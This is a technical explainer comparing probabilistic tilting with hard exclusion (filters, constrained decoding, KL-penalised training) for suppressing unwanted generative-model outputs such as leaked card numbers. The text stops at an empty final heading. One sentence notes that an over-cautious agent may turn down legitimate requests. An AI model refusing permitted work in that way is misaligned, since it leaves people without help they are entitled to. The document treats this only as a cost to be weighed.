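# Soft tilting versus hard exclusion as ways to remove unwanted model outputs

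## What it means to remove an output from a generative model

A generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples, such as texts or photographs, and then draws new examples from it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of training as bringing the model's distribution close to the unknown one that produced the data. A model can also produce unwanted outputs, such as instructions for a weapon or a stranger's bank details. Developers deal with these in two broad ways: soft tilting, which reweights the distribution so that they come up less often, and hard exclusion, which rules them out.

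A generative model produces outputs by sampling, and some outputs are more likely than others. Removing an output means lowering its probability, and it matters a good deal whether the new probability is small or exactly zero. The word "remove" is slightly misleading for both soft tilting and hard exclusion, since the model has no list of outputs from which an engineer could delete one.

### How a model assigns probabilities

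A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special token that ends the output.

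The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose that, after some question, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3, then a full stop 0.5, then the end of the text 0.8. The reply "Yes." has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. Without the factor for the end of the text, the product is 0.15, which is the probability that a reply begins with "Yes.", whatever follows. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model this way, as a distribution over whole strings that can be factored token by token, and *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses the same left-to-right product.

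The network's final layer computes probabilities with a function called softmax, which takes the exponential of a number for each token and divides each result by the sum of them all. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so no token or finite string of tokens gets a probability of exactly zero. Vieira and colleagues give an example. The program that cuts text into tokens always cuts a given text in the same way, so the training data contain only one version of each text. Even a text as short as "Hello, world" can be cut up in hundreds of other ways, and the model gives each of them some probability although none appear in its training data.

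An output's probability depends on both the network and its decoding settings. Under greedy decoding, for example, the program always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has only one possible reply and every other reply has probability zero.

Diffusion models, which are used especially to generate images, work differently. During training, a program gradually adds random noise to real images until nothing of the picture is left, and the network learns to reverse the process. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that to make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps and added a little fresh noise at every step except the last. Different random noise produces a different image, so this procedure also defines a probability distribution, but one can't calculate the probability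 of a particular image by multiplying a few numbers.

Here too the probabilities stay above zero, at least on paper. A pixel in Ho and colleagues' images takes a whole-number brightness from 0 to 255. Their formula for the last step centres a bell curve on the predicted brightness and gives each whole number the area under its own stretch of the curve. A bell curve never quite reaches zero, so every possible image gets some probability, usually an absurdly small one. (The pictures they display skip that final bit of randomness, so the argument applies to the distribution they score and only approximately to the pictures people see.)

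### Unlikely outputs and impossible ones

A distribution's support is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability. For a language model with ordinary sampling, the support contains every finite string of tokens, including those its developers don't want. Cutting the probability of a reply from one in a hundred to one in a million does not change the support.

This is a technicality for most of those strings, but not for some harmful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests that used no trick wording. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply. They also calculate that a service handling a million queries a day, each with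 a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, will produce about one harmful reply a day on average.

For a given prompt, the unmodified model gives each complete output x a probability p(x), and p is the base distribution. The unwanted set B contains the outputs that should not appear, and p(B) is their total probability under p.

For example, a shop might run an assistant that answers customers' questions and can see their records, including card numbers. The assistant must not reveal a customer's card number, but telling it so is not always enough. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) contains an example conversation in which the instructions say that card numbers are private. One user's message lists several people's numbers, another user asks for one of them, and the assistant gives the full sixteen-digit number.

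Deciding what belongs in B takes some care even here. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How can an entity meet PCI DSS requirements for PAN masking* explains that, under the card industry's rule, a screen may show at most the issuer's prefix and the last four digits, unless the business has documented a reason for showing more. "Your card ending in 4421" is therefore an acceptable reply. What belongs in B also depends on who can see the output. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on routine office and customer-service tasks. In one task, the agent has to use a traveller's card number to book a flight, then keep unnecessary personal details out of a calendar that other people can see. The card number it needs for the booking would be a leak if it appeared in the calendar.

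(The shop could also keep the full number away from the assistant altogether. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* recommend limiting the sensitive data that an AI system receives, and suggest shortened card numbers where the full one is unnecessary. That is probably the better engineering. But it changes what the model has in front of it, and the methods here apply when the number is already within reach.)

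### Scores and detectors

B is a human judgement about outputs, and no program has direct access to it. A method has to work with a stand-in.

One kind of stand-in is a score. An energy E(x) is a penalty of zero or more that is higher for worse outputs. A reward is an energy with the sign reversed, so higher is better. The term "energy" comes from energy-based models, where lower energy means higher probability, as Lai and colleagues explain. In the card case, a reply with no card digits might get an energy of 0, a reply with half the number a higher energy, and a reply with the full number the highest.

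The other kind is a detector, which gives only a yes or a no. Choosing a cut-off turns a score into a detector. Angell and colleagues did this with an automatic judge that rates replies at one of five levels from 0 to 1. In their figures, a "harmful" reply is one that the judge rated 0.75 or higher.

A detector's miss rate is the share of unwanted outputs that it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it blocks. These rates are easy to misread because they are shares of different groups. If 10 replies in 1,000 reveal a card number, a detector with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2% passes one of those 10 replies and blocks about 20 of the 990 harmless ones. Roughly two thirds of the replies it blocks are therefore harmless. Moving the detector's cut-off usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

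Both errors have counterparts in the card case. Baek and colleagues avoided simple text patterns for checking leaks because a pattern can miss sensitive data that has been reworded. Such a pattern would miss a card number that the assistant spells out as "four, two, one, one". An over-cautious agent leaks little but isn't much use because, as they also point out, it may turn down legitimate requests.

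### How far a distribution has moved

Any of these interventions replaces the base distribution p with some new distribution q. The usual measure of how far q has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) )

The divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under q to its probability under p. The natural logarithm gives a value in nats. Vieira and colleagues use base 2, which gives bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

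A calculation with two outcomes shows how it behaves. Lump all replies into "reveals the number" and "does not", and suppose the base model reveals it 10% of the time, which is far too high for a real assistant but keeps the arithmetic readable. Some intervention brings this down to 1%. Then

KL(q‖p) = 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ −0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different answer:

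KL(p‖q) = 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats.

If the intervention reduces the probability of disclosure to exactly zero, KL(q‖p) is ln(1/0.90), or about 0.105 nats, because 0 × ln 0 counts as zero by convention. KL(p‖q) is infinite because its sum contains 0.10 × ln(0.10/0). Exclusion can therefore look like a modest change or an unlimited one depending on the order of the distributions, so any statement about KL divergence has to give that order.

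The infinite case also helps explain why the model produces unwanted outputs at all. Lai and colleagues show that standard training minimises the divergence with the data distribution as the first argument and the model as the second. This divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something in the data, so training pushes the model to spread probability over everything the data contain, including the unwanted outputs.

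Grouping replies together, as above, can hide shifts in probability within each group. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, states the general rule that KL divergence never increases when both distributions are described in the same coarser way. The divergence also ignores how similar two outputs are and how bad each one is. Lu gives the example of two distributions that each put all their probability on a single point. If the points are distinct, the divergence is infinite however close they are. Similarly, a given shift of probability towards leaking a card number adds the same number of nats as an equal shift towards a spelling mistake, if both were equally likely at the start.

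### Three methods for one card number

To apply a penalty, the developer writes a score E(x), such as the energy above, and uses it to tilt the base distribution. The developer multiplies the probability of each reply x by exp(−βE(x)), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The tilt strength β sets how heavily the score counts. A reply that contains the full card number becomes less likely as β increases, but it keeps some probability as long as the penalty is finite. Developers can build the tilt into the model by further training, or apply it while a trained model is generating. Lu covers the second method for diffusion models.

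Rejection filtering leaves the model unchanged and checks its finished output. The assistant writes a complete reply, and a detector searches it for a card number before the customer sees it. If the detector flags the reply, the system discards it and either draws another or sends a refusal. The detector can be fairly precise for card numbers, because the final digit of most card numbers follows from the others by a fixed formula. A filter that recomputes this digit lets through about nine in ten random sixteen-digit strings, so it does not flag most order numbers and parcel codes. It misses digits that the assistant has written out as words.

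A rule acts earlier, during generation. In constrained decoding, a program blocks every next token that would break a formal rule, here that no reply may contain sixteen digits in a row. Once the assistant has written fifteen digits in a row, the program blocks every token that starts with another digit. Some blocking has to begin sooner, because a single token can hold several digits. The forbidden string can't appear, however much probability the model assigns it. But a ban on sixteen-digit strings only approximates a ban on card numbers. It misses American Express numbers, which have fifteen digits, and numbers with a space after every fourth digit, unless the rule accounts for spaces. It also blocks harmless strings, such as a sixteen-digit parcel code. If the assistant also books flights and the rule covers everything it types, it can't enter a sixteen-digit card number to pay for them.

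The filter and the rule are both meant to truncate the distribution, which means setting the probability of an excluded set to zero and rescaling the rest. The excluded set is whatever the detector flags or the rule describes, which may differ from B.

### The questions that decide between them

Some unwanted outputs are rare but severe. One full payment card number in a million replies may do more damage than a clumsy sentence in one reply in ten. What matters is the residual probability, the chance of an unwanted output once the method is in place. It may be too small for ordinary testing to detect.

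A customer who asks about a delivery should still get the acceptable replies that the unmodified model would have given, in the same proportions relative to each other. A method's distributional fidelity is how well it preserves those proportions. This is separate from sample quality, which is how realistic a single output is or how well it fits the prompt, so a method could leave every reply well written and still lose half the variety.

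Proving that no reply will contain sixteen digits in a row does not prove that no reply will give away a card number. The second claim needs assumptions about the score, the detector or the rule, and the proof is useful only to the extent that those assumptions hold for the system in use.

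## The two target distributions

The penalty, the filter and the rule for the card number are quite different pieces of engineering, but one formula covers what they do to the model's outputs. Each method multiplies the base probability of every output by a weight and then rescales:

q(x) = p(x) w(x) / Z, with Z = Σ p(x) w(x).

The weight w(x) is nonnegative, and dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. With suitable weights, the formula can produce any distribution that adds no new outputs. The methods differ in which weights they use.

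### Weights for tilts and filters

A tilt uses w(x) = exp(−βE(x)). At β = 1, an output with energy 0 has a weight of 1, and an output with energy 8 has a weight of about 0.0003. The weight is never zero when energies are finite, so the tilt doesn't change the support.

A perfect filter gives every acceptable output a weight of 1 and every output in B a weight of 0. If the system redraws until something passes, the replies that customers see follow the truncated distribution exactly, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues show in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024). Z is then the chance that a single draw passes, so the system needs 1/Z draws on average. (A system that refuses instead of redrawing moves the rejected probability onto the refusal message, and the other replies keep their original probabilities without rescaling.)

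For an imperfect filter, w(x) is the probability that the detector accepts x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Some programs use intermediate probabilities on purpose. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) choose which of a model's outputs human experts should label. One of their procedures draws an output from a trained model and accepts it with a probability that depends on the output. They prove that the accepted outputs follow the reweighted distribution exactly. A filter can implement a tilt in the same way. Energies are never negative, so exp(−βE(x)) always lies between 0 and 1, and a program that accepts each draw with that probability samples from the tilted distribution.

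Hard exclusion and soft tilting can also leave the same amount of B behind. Suppose a filter's detector misses a share f of B and raises no false alarms. The filter then multiplies the odds of an unwanted output, p(B)/(1 − p(B)), by f. A tilt with energy 0 for acceptable outputs and 1 for everything in B multiplies the same odds by exp(−β), so they leave the same odds when β = −ln f. A miss rate of 10% corresponds to β ≈ 2.3, 1% to β ≈ 4.6, and one in a million to β ≈ 13.8.

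In the earlier example of 10 disclosures in 1,000 replies, a tilt strength of 2.3 reduces the odds of a disclosure from 10:990 to 1:990. Excluding the replies that the detector flags has nearly the same effect. The detector misses 10% of disclosures, so 1 of the 10 remains, but it also removes about 20 replies that contain no disclosure, which leaves odds of about 1:970.

The two methods leave the same total weight on disclosures, but the disclosures that survive may differ. The tilt cuts every disclosure to a tenth of its original weight. A deterministic detector blocks most disclosures completely and does nothing to the rest, which might be the card numbers written out in words.

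### The smallest change that excludes a set

Many distributions avoid B, including some that nobody would want. For example, Kim and colleagues point out that a model that only ever produces one acceptable sentence would meet this requirement. They therefore also require the new distribution q to stay as close as possible to p, as measured by KL(q‖p). KL(p‖q) would again be infinite for every distribution that avoids B.

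The solution takes a few lines. Let A be the set of acceptable outputs, and let p_A be the truncated distribution, so that p_A(x) = p(x)/p(A) for every x in A. If q gives B no probability, then every output that q can produce has p(x) = p(A) p_A(x). Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_A) − ln p(A).

The last term does not depend on q. The term before it is zero when q equals p_A and positive otherwise, so truncation is the unique minimizer. Its KL divergence from p is −ln p(A), or −ln(1 − p(B)). Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this proof for distributions over images, and it also works for text.

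When p(B) is small, the KL divergence from excluding B is almost equal to p(B). Excluding disclosures that happen once in a million replies gives a divergence of about 0.000001 nats. By this measure, excluding something rare barely changes the distribution, provided the excluded set is exactly B.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) recommends truncation for a related reason, describing it as the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of everything that meets the condition. This is true only among distributions that put all their probability on A, since some tilts also preserve those relative probabilities but leave a little probability on B.

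The same algebra applies to a single step of constrained decoding, where the outputs are the possible next tokens. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the size of the change at each step as −ln Z, where Z is the probability the model gave to the permitted tokens. The change is small if the model was likely to pick a permitted token anyway. But making the smallest change at every step does not generally give the smallest change to the distribution over complete outputs. Kim and colleagues give the example of banning the word "bad". Deleting that token at each step and rescaling keeps the word out, but the resulting distribution differs from the truncated one.

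### The smallest change that lowers an average

Tilting answers a weaker demand. Suppose that B may keep some probability, and that the average energy under q only has to be at most some number c. Write p_β for the tilted distribution, p_β(x) = p(x) exp(−βE(x))/Z. Taking the logarithm of p_β(x)/p(x) gives −βE(x) − ln Z, and therefore, for any q whose average energy is finite,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_β) − β × (average energy under q) − ln Z.

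Suppose β is set so that the tilt's average energy is exactly c. Any other q that meets the limit has an average of c or less, so its middle term is at least as large as the tilt's. The first term is zero for the tilt and positive for every other distribution. The tilt is therefore the unique distribution that meets the limit with the least KL divergence. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this and several related results in much the same way, using little more than the fact that KL divergence is never negative.

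The right β is easy to find in principle. Zhou and colleagues show that as β grows, the average score changes at a rate equal to the score's variance under the tilted distribution. The average therefore moves in only one direction, so a program can find the β that meets the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. If the base model already meets the limit, β is zero and nothing changes.

The averaging problem becomes truncation when the limit c is zero, the strictest possible value. Energies are never negative, so giving any probability to an output with positive energy would push the average above zero. All such outputs must therefore have probability zero, and the smallest change that achieves this is truncation.

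Developers usually meet the tilt in another form. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward, often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. With the reward r(x) = −E(x), training tries to maximise

(average reward under q) − (1/β) × KL(q‖p).

If we substitute the identity above, the average energies cancel and the expression becomes (1/β) × (ln Z − KL(q‖p_β)), which is largest when q = p_β. So maximising reward minus a KL penalty has the same solution as limiting the average energy, with a penalty coefficient of 1/β. For example, a coefficient of 0.1 means a tilt strength of 10.

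*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. It sets the derivative of the objective with respect to each output's probability to zero, with an extra term (a Lagrange multiplier) to keep the probabilities summing to one. This gives ln q(x) = ln p(x) + βr(x) + constant. Both derivations give the best of all possible distributions, which a neural network in training may not be able to reach.

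### When a tilt leaves the acceptable outputs alone

An output's weight under a tilt depends only on its energy. If all acceptable outputs have energy zero, each has a weight of 1, and dividing by Z scales them all equally.

*Test-Time Constraint-Aware Diffusion Predictive Control* (Lakshminarayanan, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses this to steer a simulated robot arm. A diffusion model trained on 96 human demonstrations proposes short motion plans for reaching a goal line without hitting anything. The researchers then add forbidden regions that were not in the demonstrations. A plan that respects every constraint has zero penalty, and any other plan has a positive penalty that grows with the violation. The arm should still be able to choose among the remaining safe routes as the demonstrators did.

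Their Proposition 1 covers any such penalty, provided that the base model gives the safe plans nonzero probability. For every finite β, the safe plans keep the same relative probabilities. The total probability of unsafe plans never rises as β increases, and it tends to zero as β goes to infinity. This is because the safe plans contribute a fixed amount, p(A), to Z, while the unsafe plans contribute a sum of terms that each shrink towards zero. The total probability of the safe plans is p(A)/Z, which therefore rises towards 1.

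This works even if the energy varies among the unwanted outputs, as long as it is constant across the acceptable ones. That condition doesn't always hold exactly in practice. In the robot experiments, the penalty begins a small margin before a plan breaks a constraint, so some permitted plans also lose probability.

With exactly two values, 0 on A and 1 on B, everything has a simple formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works these out for models that earn a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In terms of energy, the residual probability is

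q(B) = p(B) exp(−β) / (1 − p(B) + p(B) exp(−β)).

The KL divergence is the same as in the two-outcome calculation in the previous section, where reducing disclosures from 10% to 1% gave 0.071 nats. That reduction requires β ≈ 2.4. Reducing disclosures to one in a million requires β ≈ 11.6 and gives 0.10535 nats, while excluding them gives 0.10536. So KL divergence provides almost no reason to stop at a small probability rather than zero, if the energy has one value on B and another everywhere else.

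The formulas also show that β means little by itself. Dymetman calculates that making 90% of outputs acceptable takes a tilt strength of about 4.4 if 10% of the base model's outputs are acceptable, about 2.2 if 50% are, and zero if 90% already are. The right β also depends on the units of the energy. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues let their controller adjust β according to how many plans failed a check, and in one layout the median β rose to the order of a thousand. Averaged over three layouts, the arm reached the goal without a violation in 82.7% of runs with adjustment and 64.7% with β fixed at 10.

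As β grows, the two-valued tilt approaches truncation in only one direction of KL divergence. Dymetman proves that KL(p_A‖p_β), the divergence from the truncated distribution to the tilted one, falls to zero. The reverse divergence is infinite at every finite β because the tilted model can still produce outputs that the truncated one cannot. The first result is reassuring about typical behaviour, but the second may matter more to a reader concerned about a single catastrophic reply.

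### Four replies to one question

Most energies vary across the acceptable outputs. Suppose the shop's assistant has only four possible replies to some question: a polite one, a curt one, a rude one, and one that discloses a card number. The developer gives them energies of 0, 1, 3 and 8, and their base probabilities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.0999 and 0.0001.

At β = 1 the weights are 1, 0.368, 0.0498 and 0.000335. Multiplying each by its base probability gives 0.6, 0.1104, 0.00497 and 0.000000034, which add up to Z ≈ 0.715. Dividing each product by Z gives the row for the tilt below.

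| Distribution | Polite | Curt | Rude | Discloses | Average energy | KL(q‖p), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 0.601 | 0 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.839 | 0.154 | 0.0070 | 0.000000047 | 0.175 | 0.160 |
| Exclude disclosure | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.0999 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.0001 |
| Exclude disclosure and rudeness | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.105 |

The tilt makes disclosure about 2,100 times less likely. It also changes the ratio of polite to curt replies from 2:1 to about 5.4:1, although both may be acceptable. Excluding only the disclosure keeps that ratio at 2:1 and gives a distribution that diverges from the original by 0.0001 nats, about 1/1,600 of the divergence the tilt causes.

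The difference comes from the other three energies, not from the softness of the tilt. If the developer keeps the energy of 8 for disclosure but sets the other three to zero, the tilt at β = 1 gives disclosure a probability of about 0.000000034, slightly lower than before, and the KL divergence drops to just under 0.0001 nats. Nearly all of the original 0.16 nats came from discouraging curt and rude replies. A developer who wants a more polite assistant may consider that worthwhile, but it did very little to protect the card number.

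The example can also be used to check the reward formula. At β = 1, the average reward minus the KL penalty is −0.601 for the base model, −0.439 for the model that excludes both rudeness and disclosure, and −0.335 for the tilt. The last figure equals ln Z, as it should. Training that maximizes this objective will move a model toward the tilt, which has a small chance of disclosure, rather than toward a model that never discloses anything.

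### Comparing them at the same average score

Zhou and colleagues compare the two targets directly and favour the tilt. They want to learn what a particular internal feature of an image-recognition model responds to, rather than to remove outputs, so they look for images that activate the feature strongly. The score s(x) is the strength of the activation. Truncation keeps only the images that score above a threshold, and the tilt multiplies each image's probability by exp(βs(x)).

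When the two methods are set to reach the same average score, the tilted distribution has a lower KL divergence from the base distribution than the truncated one does, unless the two are identical. This is because the tilted distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the base of all distributions with that average, and the truncated distribution is one of them.

They also object that truncated samples crowd near the threshold. Higher scores are usually rarer, so most images that pass the threshold only just pass it. The share of passing images that fall in a narrow band just above the threshold is roughly the band's width times the hazard rate, which is the density of scores at the threshold divided by the probability of exceeding it. Tilting lowers this rate because it favours higher scores among the images that pass.

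Truncation can concentrate samples near the threshold much more than a tilt with the same average score. Suppose scores follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 3. Truncation keeps only the samples above 3. Their average score is only 3.28, and about 28% of them lie within 0.1 of the threshold. A tilt with the same average shifts the whole bell curve up by 3.28, and about 6% of its samples above 3 lie within 0.1 of the threshold. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 5.4 nats for the tilt and 6.6 nats for truncation.

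Zhou and colleagues test the comparison on points in a plane. The base distribution has four round clusters, and the score runs from 0 in the direction of one cluster to 8 in the opposite direction. They measure distance from the base distribution by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. The distance is 0.20 for truncation and 0.15 for the tilt at an average score of 5, 0.42 and 0.31 at 6, and 0.62 and 0.51 at 7. The theorem concerns KL divergence and doesn't guarantee that the tilt is also closer in total variation, so the test adds some evidence. Truncation is also more sensitive to the target score, since raising it from 7 to 7.08 moves the truncated distribution by 0.035 and the tilted one by 0.019.

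This seems a fair argument for using the tilt to understand a feature, but a much weaker one for using it to remove outputs. In the bell-curve example, about 39% of the tilted samples score below 3. That doesn't matter to someone who wants strongly activating images on the whole, but if the threshold is the limit of what is permitted, all of those samples break the rule. Matching the averages hides this because very high scores offset the low ones.

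The four replies show the same thing with the signs reversed. Excluding rudeness and disclosure lowers the average energy to 0.333. A tilt with β ≈ 0.44 has the same average, and its divergence from the original distribution is smaller, as the theorem requires, at 0.052 nats, about half that of the exclusion. But 3.3% of its replies are rude, and between three and four in a million disclose a card number. If the developer set out to remove those replies, the tilt does so less completely than the exclusion.

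Crowding is also less of a worry for removal, because a filter against rare outputs keeps the common part of the distribution rather than the rare part. If it excludes one output in 10,000, every other output becomes only about 0.01% more likely, including those near the cut-off. The total variation between a truncated distribution and its base is the probability that was excluded. A distance of 0.62 therefore means that Zhou and colleagues' threshold discarded 62% of the base distribution, far more than a filter against a rare disclosure would. The tilt still has one advantage near the cut-off, because it lowers the probability of replies that are almost bad enough to exclude, and truncation does not.

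A model can have a lower average energy than another and still produce severe outputs more often. In the base model above, disclosure contributes only 0.0008 to the average energy of 0.601. A model that gave the four replies probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 would have a lower average energy, 0.45, but would disclose card numbers a hundred times as often. An exact tilt can't cause this, because it always reduces the probability of the highest-energy outputs, but a limit on average energy allows it.

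*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) makes this criticism of Safe RLHF, a method that trains language models on human judgements of helpfulness and harm while limiting the average harm. The paper proposes comparing the whole range of harm scores instead, so that the trained model is less likely than the original to produce very harmful outputs. The model with the better average would fail that test because of its disclosures.

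To keep a set B out, the natural quantity to limit is its probability, q(B). This is the average of an energy that is 1 on B and 0 elsewhere, so the earlier derivation still applies. The least change is a two-valued tilt if the limit on q(B) is above zero, and truncation if it is zero. If B contains the rude and disclosing replies and is allowed the same 3.3% that the graded tilt left, the two-valued tilt requires a change of 0.033 nats, compared with 0.052 for the graded tilt, and keeps the ratio of polite to curt replies at 2:1.

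## How a tilted distribution is sampled or trained

A tilted distribution is easy to write down but hard to sample from, because Z adds up a term for every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different replies of 100 tokens, far too many for any program to score.

A language model also writes one token at a time, so it has to follow the tilt before there is a finished reply to score. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, give the exact rule for doing this. Let V(s) be the average weight, exp(−βE), of the finished outputs that the base model would produce from a partial output s. The tilted probability of the next token a is then

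p(a | s) × V(s followed by a) / V(s).

V is a value function. If the weights are 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for unwanted ones, V(s) is the probability that the finished output will be acceptable. Under a tilt, unwanted outputs have a small positive weight, so they still contribute a little to V(s).

Suppose the shop's assistant has written "Your card number", and the base model gives "ends" a probability of 0.7 and "is" a probability of 0.3. The full number is disclosed in 1% of continuations after "ends" and 90% after "is". With an energy of 1 for disclosure, 0 for everything else and β = 4.6, a disclosure has a weight of 0.01, so the average weight V is 0.990 after "ends" and 0.109 after "is". Multiplying by the base probabilities and rescaling gives 0.955 for "ends" and 0.045 for "is". The tilt makes "is" rarer because a disclosure usually follows it, even though neither word is objectionable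 in itself. A program would have to follow every continuation to its end to compute these numbers exactly.

All practical methods therefore approximate the tilted distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, separate choosing a target distribution from getting a model to follow it, and point out that either can go wrong on its own. A carefully designed energy does little good if the sampler's outputs don't follow that distribution.

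### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains the tilt into the model. It needs the base model p, a reward r and some prompts, and produces a new model that runs without a scorer. At each training step, the current model q generates replies, and a program scores each one as r(x) − (1/β) ln(q(x)/p(x)). The score therefore falls as a reply becomes more likely than it was under p. The program then adjusts the network to make replies with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

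This penalty was already common in 2022, but according to Korbak and colleagues, few people understood why it was used. Without the penalty, a model maximises its average reward by always giving the single best-scoring reply, a failure they call distribution collapse. Even a perfect reward and unlimited exploration wouldn't prevent this, because nothing in the objective favours variety. Researchers had already seen partial versions in translation, summarisation and story generation, where trained models became less fluent and more repetitive. Dymetman notes that when many replies tie for the top score, as they do with a pass-or-fail reward, every mixture of them scores equally well, so the objective doesn't favour keeping the base model's proportions.

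With the penalty, the optimal distribution is the tilt derived earlier. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(βr) as the evidence. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior. Training is then variational inference, a search through the distributions a network can represent for the one closest to the posterior in KL(q‖p_β). *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports their account of the penalty. Diversity kept falling throughout training when the penalty was absent. Adding it preserved some diversity but lowered performance on the training tasks, and this trade was worthwhile only if the base model was already reasonably capable.

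The closest distribution a network can represent may still be a poor match for the target. Dymetman shows this with an example small enough to calculate exactly. There are 27 possible outputs, each made of three digits from 0 to 2, and an output is valid if its first and last digits match. In the trained model, the last digit can depend only on the middle one. About 35% of the base model's outputs are valid. At β = 5, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous digit. At β = 10, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The truncated distribution would give about 49% to the other six valid outputs, which get very little probability from the trained model.

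This happens because a stronger tilt multiplies any advantage in validity by β, while the penalty for moving away from the base model stays the same. Past some point, a slightly more valid model scores better no matter how much variety it has lost. Dymetman also finds a handicapped model that stays much closer to the truncated distribution, but only about 39% of its outputs are valid, so it would be a poor choice for removing invalid ones. The handicap isn't the whole explanation, since at strong tilts training from the base model led to collapse even when the network could represent the target perfectly.

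Collapse is probably a smaller danger when the unwanted set is rare. If the reward is −1 on B and 0 elsewhere, removing B completely improves the objective by at most β × p(B) nats. For p(B) = 0.0001 and β = 10, that is 0.001 nats, which puts little pressure on the model to lose the base model's variety, but also little pressure on it to remove B. This reasoning does not cover rewards that vary among the acceptable outputs. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as a small penalty, the target distribution is itself concentrated, so even a perfect optimiser would produce a narrow range of outputs.

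Rare outputs cause a more practical problem, because training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only if the model produces it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues tested this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), using a small model, the prompt "This man is a" and replies of at most two tokens. These were short enough for them to calculate the total probability of a list of bad words, mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress.

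Zhao and colleagues' remedy, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce low-reward replies, which is in effect a tilt in the opposite direction, and then lowers the main model's probability of producing them. In the two-token test, the probability of a bad word fell much further, with almost no loss of average reward. RePULSe also improved the balance between average reward and bad outputs in two larger tests, although the biggest model had only about a billion parameters. They expect the method to have more difficulty with a model that already behaves well, since the second model would have few bad replies to learn from.

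### Reweighting one token at a time

Controlled decoding leaves the base model unchanged and applies the exact token rule with an estimate of V. A second network, trained to predict from a partial reply how the finished reply will score, supplies that estimate. At each step the base model gives probabilities for the next token, the second network rates the candidates, and a program multiplies the two, rescales the results and draws a token. Producing a single reply takes roughly the compute needed to generate one and score it along the way.

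*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes this procedure and a coarser block version, in which the base model writes several short continuations, the program keeps the one with the highest predicted score, and the process repeats from there. The token version can take a lot of computation if the network has to rate the whole vocabulary at every step. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) therefore rates only the base model's most probable candidates. If the program draws only from those candidates, every other token has zero probability, so the procedure is partly a truncation.

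The token version would sample the tilted distribution exactly if V were perfect, so its errors come from the learned estimate of V. These errors can compound over a reply. If the estimate distorts a token's relative probability by 1% at each of 500 steps, always in the same direction, the relative probability of the whole reply is off by a factor of about 145.

Sometimes the value network's estimate is useless. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), controlled decoding gave Llama-3-8B no improvement over the untouched model on a standard set of conversations about helpfulness and harm. The paper's explanation is that the network's predictions were not meaningfully related to the replies' final scores. The same network design had worked in two other experiments, where a different model supplied the training replies, so success in one setting is weak evidence of success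 in another.

### Importance resampling and sequential Monte Carlo

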